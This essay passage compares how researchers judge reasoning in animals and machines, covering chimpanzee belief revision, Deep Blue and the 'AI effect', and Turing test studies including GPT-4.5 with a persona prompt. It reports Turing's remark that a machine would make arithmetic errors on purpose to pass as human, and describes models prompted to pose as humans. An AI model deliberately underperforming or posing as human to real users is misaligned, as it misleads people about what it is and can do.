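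One control is to give D a higher past reward rate than B. If the same animal gets another 1,000 trials of D against E and is still right 90% of the time, it will have been rewarded for 990 of its 1,010 choices of D, or 98%. An animal that relies on past rewards should then switch to D, whereas one that has worked out the order should still choose B.

In another control, the animal learns two ordered lists separately, A to E and F to J, and then learns to choose E over F. D comes before G in the combined order, but D was near the bottom of its list and G near the top of its own, so an animal that relies on past rewards will tend to choose G.

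Success on both tests would be strong evidence against the simple reward account. It would not show that the animal reasons from premises, since it might arrange the shapes along a mental line and compare their positions. Humans may well solve such problems this way too. Using a mental line involves more than remembering rewards but does not require logical deduction, so the choice between association and reasoning is too crude here.

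### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In October 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* on whether chimpanzees revise their beliefs rationally. They ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. Each included 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

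In the first two experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes. The chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other box and chose again. In the first experiment, the strong clue was seeing the food and the weak clue was hearing a rattle when the researcher shook the box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary, reports that the 15 animals switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second, p < .001 in both). An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in either order.

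The chimpanzees gave more weight to seeing food than to hearing it, and more to hearing it than to traces of it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as other choices, so between a quarter and a third of their choices were not rational.

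Association could explain these results. The sight of food predicts food better than a rattle does, and the animal needs only to follow the better predictor. Engelmann himself says in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, "You can revise your beliefs without really thinking about the evidence". In the third experiment, the chimpanzees received a strong clue for one of three boxes, a weak clue for another and none for the third. When the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees consistently chose the one with the weak clue. They had evidently registered the weak clue, though a learned liking for rattles would produce the same choice. In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after hearing a new clue, food dropping into the box, than after hearing the same rattle again.

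The fifth experiment is harder to explain by association. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose it, and the researcher then took out either a stone or a leaf. Neither is food, but only the stone could have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass, and the researcher then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect did not depend on whether the clue was seen or heard. The other box became more appealing only because the evidence for the first had been undermined.

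The philosophical question remains open because an animal might treat a rattle and a stone together as a poor sign of food without considering why it chose the box. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* compares such unreflective responses to an amoeba following chemical signals towards food. Engelmann finds the behaviour hard to explain without some kind of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, is more cautious about what the chimpanzees are thinking, because nobody knows how an animal without language would represent "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple". Davidson's defenders could accept every result and still deny that the chimpanzee ever thinks it was wrong.

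Other experiments come closer to showing that apes know they could be mistaken. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose a cup and were then offered a smaller but certain reward instead. They accepted it more often when they had not seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes that had equally strong evidence for two places looked again before deciding, and looked first where they had originally expected the food. However, a feeling of uncertainty, without any concept of belief, might have the same effect.

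Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* says people had long considered this kind of belief revision exclusive to humans. Schleihauf now says humans are special because "We give and ask for reasons." This is a sensible account of how humans differ from chimpanzees. It would be moving the goalposts only if someone used it to deny that the chimpanzees had weighed evidence. Even the social side of reasoning may be a matter of degree. In a further experiment, chimpanzees changed their choice more often when a competitor had evidence and they had none than in the reverse case, although the statistical support was much weaker (p = .043).

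Not all humans respond selectively when evidence turns out to be unreliable, either. In *Nonverbal Rationality*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with informants of differing reliability, and found unselective responses in all three groups, to different degrees. Their task differs from the one with boxes, so the results do not show that chimpanzees outdo toddlers. But if reasoning requires this ability, young children may not count as reasoning.

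### Measuring animals and machines against people

Buckner believes that sceptics often compare animals with an idealized human, which he calls anthropofabulation. They define an ability by the way humans happen to show it, and they overestimate how well humans show it. People tend to picture their own thinking as dispassionate and free from habit and subtle cues, but much psychological research suggests otherwise. The tests can also be unfair. In some comparisons, a child sat on a familiar carer's lap and dealt with another human, while a chimpanzee dealt with strangers of another species from behind plexiglass.

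Morgan's canon mentions only animals, but researchers need the same caution with human infants, whom they can also overestimate. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one puppet helped it and another pushed it down. The babies mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that the babies preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper. When this team moved the bounce to the scenes with the other puppet, the babies preferred that puppet instead. The original team disputed the new experiment, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

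Buckner applies his charge to AI as well. Critics say that neural networks need millions of examples, whereas a child can learn from one. Buckner replies that a baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and its brain may replay the experience during sleep, so he thinks a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples. Critics also point to a network that labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after the image was changed too slightly for people to notice. Buckner replies that such networks must pick a label from a fixed list, and that people given the same list can often predict which label a network will give to images that look meaningless.

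The charge of anthropofabulation is weaker when researchers have tested humans on the same task instead of assuming that they do well. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and OpenAI's GPT models letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The study tested GPT-3 and some later models, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

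Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the methods of comparative psychology, including controls for rival explanations, as do Voudouris and colleagues. Such controls can show that a machine is more capable than its mistakes suggest. Language models have often made mistakes in sums with large numbers, which could be because they cannot do arithmetic or because of how the digits are grouped when they process them. Voudouris and colleagues report that grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve the answers.

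Mitchell also points to a case study by Rane and colleagues that uses transitive inference to show how principles from animal research apply to LLMs. Like an animal, a model can give the right answer without making the inference. If it reads that an elephant is bigger than a dog and a dog is bigger than a mouse, it may conclude that the elephant is bigger than the mouse only because its training text contained that fact. Invented names in an arbitrary order rule this out. Premises that contradict common knowledge lead a model that relies on remembered facts to the wrong answer, as the extra trials of D against E do for an animal that relies on past rewards.

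## Chess and the claim that solved problems stop counting as intelligence

Early AI researchers started with chess, a game that seemed to take all the reasoning a person has, whereas researchers who study animals usually start with a simple task and ask whether success at it takes any reasoning. Chess involves almost no luck, few people play it well, and those who do are considered brilliant. Many people therefore expected that a machine able to beat the best players would have to be intelligent.

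### What a chess machine would prove

The mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess in a 1950 article, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He chose the problem partly because people generally think skilful play requires thought. If a machine played skilfully, he wrote, they would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanized or restrict their concept of thinking. Leakey posed much the same choice ten years later about chimpanzees and tools.

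Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, said in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that somebody might find a device that was as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg, and that played excellent chess without telling us anything about how people think, but they saw no sign of one.

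Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty.

Some critics never accepted chess as a test of intelligence. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), Alan Turing was at first happy to use chess as a testbed for machine intelligence. In 1949 his critics, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed it as unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, and asked for mastery of language instead. No program could play a decent game at the time, so they cannot have been reacting to a machine's success.

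In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI researchers were delighted, and Dreyfus is often remembered as the sceptic whom a chess program proved wrong. He protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that machines could not improve. His defeat also had no bearing on his deeper claim, that good players sense which part of the board matters rather than counting through possibilities.

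In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a falsifiable guess that no program that could only play chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

### How Deep Blue played

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It won two games, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before, and IBM improved the machine before the rematch.

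Deep Blue chose its moves mostly by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. At the end of each line of play, it scored the position based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the kings. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best move.

Chess is difficult to search because the number of possible lines grows so quickly. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means $35^6$ lines, or about 1.8 billion. A method called alpha-beta search avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now evaluating another. If one of the opponent's replies to this second move wins the queen, the program can reject the move without checking the remaining replies. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to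 check only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion lines to get the same answer as a full search. Deep Blue combined this method with special chips that let it examine roughly 200 million positions per second, and with a library of openings prepared with the help of grandmasters.

John McCarthy, one of several people who independently invented alpha-beta search, was unimpressed by its results. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes his view that chess programs capture some human abilities but rely on the limited number of moves available at each turn. In Go, a player typically has about 250 legal moves, and it is much harder than in chess to judge who is ahead by counting pieces.

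### What people said about the machine

Kasparov changed his mind about Deep Blue more than once. In Time magazine in 1996, he described a game in which it gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, as a strong human might, and said he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that the computer had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back. He asked whether a move he might have made himself was still intelligent if the machine made it for entirely different reasons.

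During the 1997 match, Garry Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue in the second game, which IBM denied. In 2010 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was "intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

Hofstadter gave up his prediction early. After the computer won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it did not. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. The following year, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

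McDermott and Hofstadter agreed about how Deep Blue worked, but they meant different things by "thinking about chess". McDermott meant whatever produces good moves, while Hofstadter meant the way people produce them. Nwadike and colleagues hold that reasoning is a kind of search. Alpha-beta search uses what it has found so far to decide what to examine next, so by their definition Deep Blue's process counts as reasoning, though only about chess.

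### Thirty years from amateur to champion

Chess also has something that most tests of intelligence lack, a rating scale that covers beginners, champions and machines. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two of them. If a player has rating $R_p$ and the opponent $R_o$, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

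$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R_p)/400}}$$

Equally rated players should each average 0.5. With a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5 and $E$ is about 0.76. With a 400-point lead, $E$ is about 0.91. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains rating points, and a player who did worse loses them.

Adding 500 points to everybody's chess rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating measures a player's strength only relative to others in the pool. The humans in the pool also change. Bobby Fischer was rated about 2,785 when he held the world title in 1972, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014. Titles depend on ratings too. In the United States a master is someone rated 2,200, and a grandmaster needs to reach 2,500 on the international scale and have some strong tournament results.

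The table gives ratings for three programs and the score the formula predicts for each against a champion rated 2,800. These figures are approximate because American and international ratings differ a little.

| Year | What happened | Approximate rating | Expected score against a 2,800 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack beats an amateur in a tournament | 1,500 | 0.0006 |
| 1983 | Belle earns the American master title | 2,250 | 0.04 |
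| 1988 | Deep Thought beats the grandmaster Bent Larsen | 2,550 | 0.19 |

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of six, or 0.58 per game, which would correspond to a lead of about 60 rating points. But six games are very few, and Kasparov's score in the first match had corresponded to a lead of about 120. The 1997 victory showed that a machine could beat the champion, but it left open whether machines were now better than champions. Kasparov drew a match with another program in 2003. The question was largely settled only after Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006.

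Programs reached "human-level chess" in 1967, 1983, 1997 or 2006, depending on which humans they are compared with. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, more than a decade after Dreyfus had lost to the program Mac Hack. A program stronger than Dreyfus but weaker than Levy could be called above or below human level, depending on which man was the standard.

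From 1967 to 1997 the best programs gained around 40 points a year. Newell described this pattern in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), writing that AI takes up one task after another, first with crude programs and then with gradual refinements. People who followed only the matches against champions would have seen a sudden change, because they were comparing the machines with one person near the top of a continuous scale. As the last column of the table shows, a program can gain 750 points and still lose nearly every game against the champion, and then a few hundred more make it a serious rival.

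### The AI effect

Many AI researchers regard the reaction to Deep Blue as an example of the AI effect. Turing described something similar decades earlier. In a 1948 report quoted by Gonçalves, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behavior, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in it. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said that as soon as people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and call it donkey-work. He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand".

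The best-known version of this claim comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom Hofstadter quoted in 1979 as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said he had actually described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired in 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

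Tesler's two versions describe different things. If "AI" is whatever hasn't been done yet, the reason may be how researchers and companies name their work. Software that reads printed text began as a problem in AI, but people stopped calling it AI once it became an ordinary product, and outsiders wondered why the field never seemed to achieve anything. This can happen without anyone changing their view of intelligence. The version about intelligence is a more serious accusation, that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence only because a machine has done it.

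Turing's remark about the brain shows why knowing how Deep Blue works is not a good enough reason to deny that it is intelligent. Human thinking also has causes, and neuroscientists may one day trace them in detail. If explaining how a move came about proved that no thought went into it, then explaining Kasparov's moves in this way would prove that he wasn't thinking either.

Knowing how something works is sometimes a good reason to deny that it has an ability. The discovery that the horse Clever Hans was reading faces, for example, explained when he would fail. Deep Blue had no such weakness. It played strong chess against an opponent who was trying to beat it, in positions nobody had seen before. Knowing how it worked was no reason to deny that it could play chess, but it gave people good reason to expect it could do nothing else.

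### Whether chess was a poor test

Deep Blue beat the best chess player alive, but it didn't have general intelligence. It couldn't play draughts or hold a conversation. Hofstadter had expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, so he was wrong about what winning requires.

On this view, dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was an ordinary correction. People had seen that humans who played chess well could also do many other things, and had inferred that anything able to play chess could do those things too. The inference was shaky even for humans. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. For the same reason, nobody should conclude from a child's brilliant chess alone that the child is good at law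 or cookery.

This defence is stronger because Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the possibility in 1958. Deep Blue was roughly the wheel they had imagined, which they said would not reveal how people think. Anyone who had taken that exception seriously could dismiss Deep Blue as a model of the mind without changing any criterion.

Some objections to Deep Blue were weaker than others. Its inability to do anything but play chess is a good reason to deny that it had general intelligence. The objection that it only calculates is weaker, because grandmasters calculate too and nobody counts that against them. Critics in 1997 also often complained that it won by brute force, and this did describe a real difference, since Deep Blue examined far more positions per second than Kasparov, who could manage only a few.

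Later programs removed much of the basis for the complaint that machines won at chess only by brute-force search. According to Scientific American, people had regarded Go as harder for machines than chess, and they drew comparisons with Kasparov's defeat when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Moving from chess to Go was fair, because Go's much larger number of possible moves had always been a reason to expect chess methods to fail there. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with a separately trained network for each. At chess, it beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Few people concluded that AlphaZero had general intelligence, so either narrowness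 had been the important objection all along or no way of playing would have satisfied the critics.

Measuring resource use is another way to make the complaint about brute force definite. Nadin (2023), in *Intelligence at any price?*, argues that a machine's intelligence reflects how adequate its means are to its performance, and proposes comparing natural and artificial performance by the energy and data they need. AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime, so it would score poorly on data however well it played. This measure treats intelligence as a matter of degree and applies the same standard to people and machines. But it also means that a program could become more intelligent by running on a more energy-efficient chip, even if its moves stayed the same. Nadin also doubts that anyone can say whether artificial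 general intelligence is a moving target while the definition of AI remains ambiguous. This is a fair warning to both sides, because nobody can prove that a definition has changed if it was never fixed.

The new bar would have to fix another problem with the old one. Almost no human can beat the world chess champion, so that feat could never have marked the line between reasoning and not reasoning. At most it could have been evidence of reasoning, and it stopped being good evidence of general reasoning once a machine built only for chess achieved it.

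### Experiments on whether people move the bar

The stories about chess cannot show how common the AI effect is, because people who believe in it pick the examples. Psychologists have tried to measure it, starting from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by contrast with other groups. If another group starts to resemble theirs in one respect, they may protect the contrast by attaching more importance to another difference.

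In a preliminary study reported in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that a human Go champion's defeat by a machine threatened people's sense of humanity as rational and refined. They proposed that people compensate by valuing other human attributes.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known experiments, published in 2023. Simmons (2023) describes the design in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* The researchers listed ten attributes they thought humans share with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten they thought distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and being moral. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, slightly so on the shared attributes and much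 more so on the distinctive ones.

About 800 other people then read an article, either on the AI revolution or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further experiments tested whether this happened because people tend to see nonhuman things as human, or because they wanted to give the answers the researchers were looking for. Simply telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. About 5,000 people took part in all. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin note that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

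Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down the attributes that AI shares, but participants who had read about AI rated logic as no less essential to being human than the others did. This makes the study hard to cite as proof of moving goalposts, although the researchers named their result "the AI effect". McCorduck and Brooks complain that people stop counting a task as intelligent when a machine does it, whereas these participants gave more weight to other attributes without downgrading the shared ones. The researchers also asked what is essential to being human rather than what requires intelligence. A person can believe that love is more essential to humanity than chess and still regard chess as a test of the intellect.

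No other group seems to have repeated the trees experiment directly. The closest study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found almost the reverse. Its three experiments involved 920 people in China and distinguished agency (the capacity to think and act) from experience (the capacity to feel). In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

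The average was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. The first group was 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) below the second and 0.59 below the third, both moderate differences. In the second experiment, with 350 people, the averages were 4.85 after the text on capable robots and 5.27 after the other text. Ratings of experience were much higher and hardly differed, at 6.12 and 6.19.

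Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict earlier studies. They suggest that those studies used abilities such as computation, which people had long regarded as shared by humans and machines. That explains only part of the difference, because Santoro and Monin's shared attributes also included logic, language and communication. The wording of the scale may explain more. It compares humans *versus* robots, so someone who has just learned that robots plan well may answer closer to the robots' end without thinking planning any less important for people.

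The evidence that a feeling of threat drives the change is also modest. In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked people whether the differences between humans and machines were becoming flimsy. They estimated that this feeling accounted for 0.08 points of the 0.42-point effect, or about a fifth. In the third, they tried to induce the feeling by telling 165 people that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency and another 165 that it was not. The two groups' ratings of agency differed by only 0.21 points (p = .034).

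Experiments on art test more directly the accusation that people discount an achievement because a machine produced it. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it, because they saw it as less creative. Only the supposed maker changed, and testing the complaint about chess would require the same kind of comparison. Even so, people may care about the life and effort behind a painting in a way they don't care about the history of a chess move.

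*AI-induced dehumanization* finds that when AI displays social and emotional skills, people can come to see humans, such as employees, as less human, instead of stressing how humans differ from machines. Their judgement of how human other people are shifts towards their lower judgement of the machine. When the AI has abilities that no human could have, this effect weakens and people contrast the two.

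None of these experiments tested whether AI researchers revise their criteria out of wounded pride. The participants were members of the public who read a short text and filled in a rating scale, whereas Hofstadter had thought about chess for years and gave a reason for changing his mind. Turing's remarks suggest that experts should be more prone to the AI effect than the public, since experts know the rules the machine follows. To test for pride, someone would have to ask researchers what they would conclude from a result before it happened, then ask the same people again afterwards. A researcher who changed a criterion out of pride might still be right about the new one, which has to be judged by the argument for it.

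## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas proposed to replace it

Deep Blue could only play chess, so a better test of general intelligence would have to cover many subjects. Alan Turing had already proposed one in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation about anything.

### The imitation game

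Turing's game begins with a man and a woman, who sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often if a machine takes the man's place. People now usually describe the game as one between a machine and a person who both claim to be human.

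Turing wanted the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If "think" means whatever people commonly use it to mean, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, and he found that absurd. The game also separates mental abilities from physical ones. The interrogator sees only text, so a machine isn't penalized for lacking human skin or a human voice.

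One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error. He later explains that a machine playing this game would make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so even in his version of the test, a machine sometimes does better by seeming less able.

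Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow at arithmetic, and a machine might think in a way that looks nothing like human thought. Turing considered this a strong objection, but one that matters only if the machine fails. He offered the game as a way to show that a machine thinks, and a machine that lost might still be thinking.

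He also replied to what he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who make these arguments concede that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do something else, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose and most with very little storage, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English. He added that when people learn how a machine could do one of these things, they find the method "really rather base", much like the donkey-work he spoke of in 1952.

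Turing's reply rebuts a bad reason for believing the lists of things machines supposedly can't do, but it doesn't show that a machine can do any of them. Some items are also easier to check than others. A machine could refute the claim that machines can't use words properly by doing so, whereas nobody has a test for enjoying strawberries.

### How a forecast became a pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about $10^9$ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

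The 70% figure is a forecast, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was never Turing's criterion. His criterion compares two error rates, one with the machine in the game and one without it. Either way, the game produces a percentage that measures how well a machine imitates people, and somebody has to choose the threshold for passing.

People have set different thresholds for passing the Turing test. One is that the machine must fool interrogators 30% of the time, meaning that they are right 70% of the time. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London used this threshold to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge.

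Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have used two other thresholds for passing. In their early experiments, each participant talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine, and decided which it was. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and correctly identified humans in only 66%. They concluded that GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for humans, but said GPT-4 had passed because participants did no better than chance at identifying it. GPT-4 had gained about four points and was still 13 points behind the humans. The main change was in the standard of comparison, from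 the human rate to chance.

These two standards can give different results only when the interrogator talks to one partner at a time, because the interrogator can then judge every partner to be a machine. In the three-party game, the interrogator must choose which of two partners is the person, so the rates at which the person and the machine are chosen add up to 100%, and a machine that does as well as people scores 50%.

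### GPT-4.5 against real people

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

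They gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves out full stops, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world.

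The study also included OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The study used ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they had been guessing, even ELIZA would have scored about 50%. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
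| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA scored significantly below 50% among the undergraduates, but not among the Prolific participants. If the threshold is 30%, both models pass overall even without the persona, and ELIZA comes within three points of passing among the Prolific participants. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was therefore not demanding, at least with interrogators like these.

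If a machine's conversation were exactly like the human participants', interrogators would pick it as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they noticed some difference between it and the people, and it matched their idea of a human better than the people did.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Many who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to; for instance, it was rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is and does not directly measure intelligence.

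They do reject the suggestion that the models won by cheap tricks. They argue that tricks alone could not make a model seem more human than an actual person, which it had to do each time to win. This argument is less convincing when conversations last only about eight messages, because the person rarely had a chance to show much thought either. The persona prompt told GPT-4.5 to act as if it knew less, yet raised its score by 37 points, so better reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain. Critics have said since at least 1964 that human judges are too easy to fool, so people who discount GPT-4.5's result for that reason are not inventing a new standard.

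Later experiments have given mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish language and culture would make a language model easier to detect. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model met the criterion for passing. But 33 decided games are too few to rule out the possibility that the judges would be right two times out of three in the long run.

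Speech seems harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to recorded dialogues classified 73% of them correctly, and 84% of those between a human and a machine. Turing had deliberately kept voices out of the game, so this doesn't reverse the result for text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can spot the machine, using transcripts from a study with the same design and number of participants as the 2025 experiment. It therefore doesn't replicate that experiment's result with new people.

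### A machine that looks up its replies

A longer test with expert interrogators would answer many of these complaints. But the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no conversation, however long or searching, could settle whether a machine is intelligent. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not having more than somebody else, so he treated it as a binary property.

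Block began by improving the test. Human judges can be gullible. ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Judges can also be prejudiced, and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore removed the judge and considered a definition on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that would meet this definition without any intelligence:

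1. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and sends its second sentence, B.
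4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and sends its fourth sentence, and so on for the whole hour.

Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability.

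Block says his argument only needs such a machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build one. He calculates that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible conversation is about what the word means, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. We can reject that definition without having a better one, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive.

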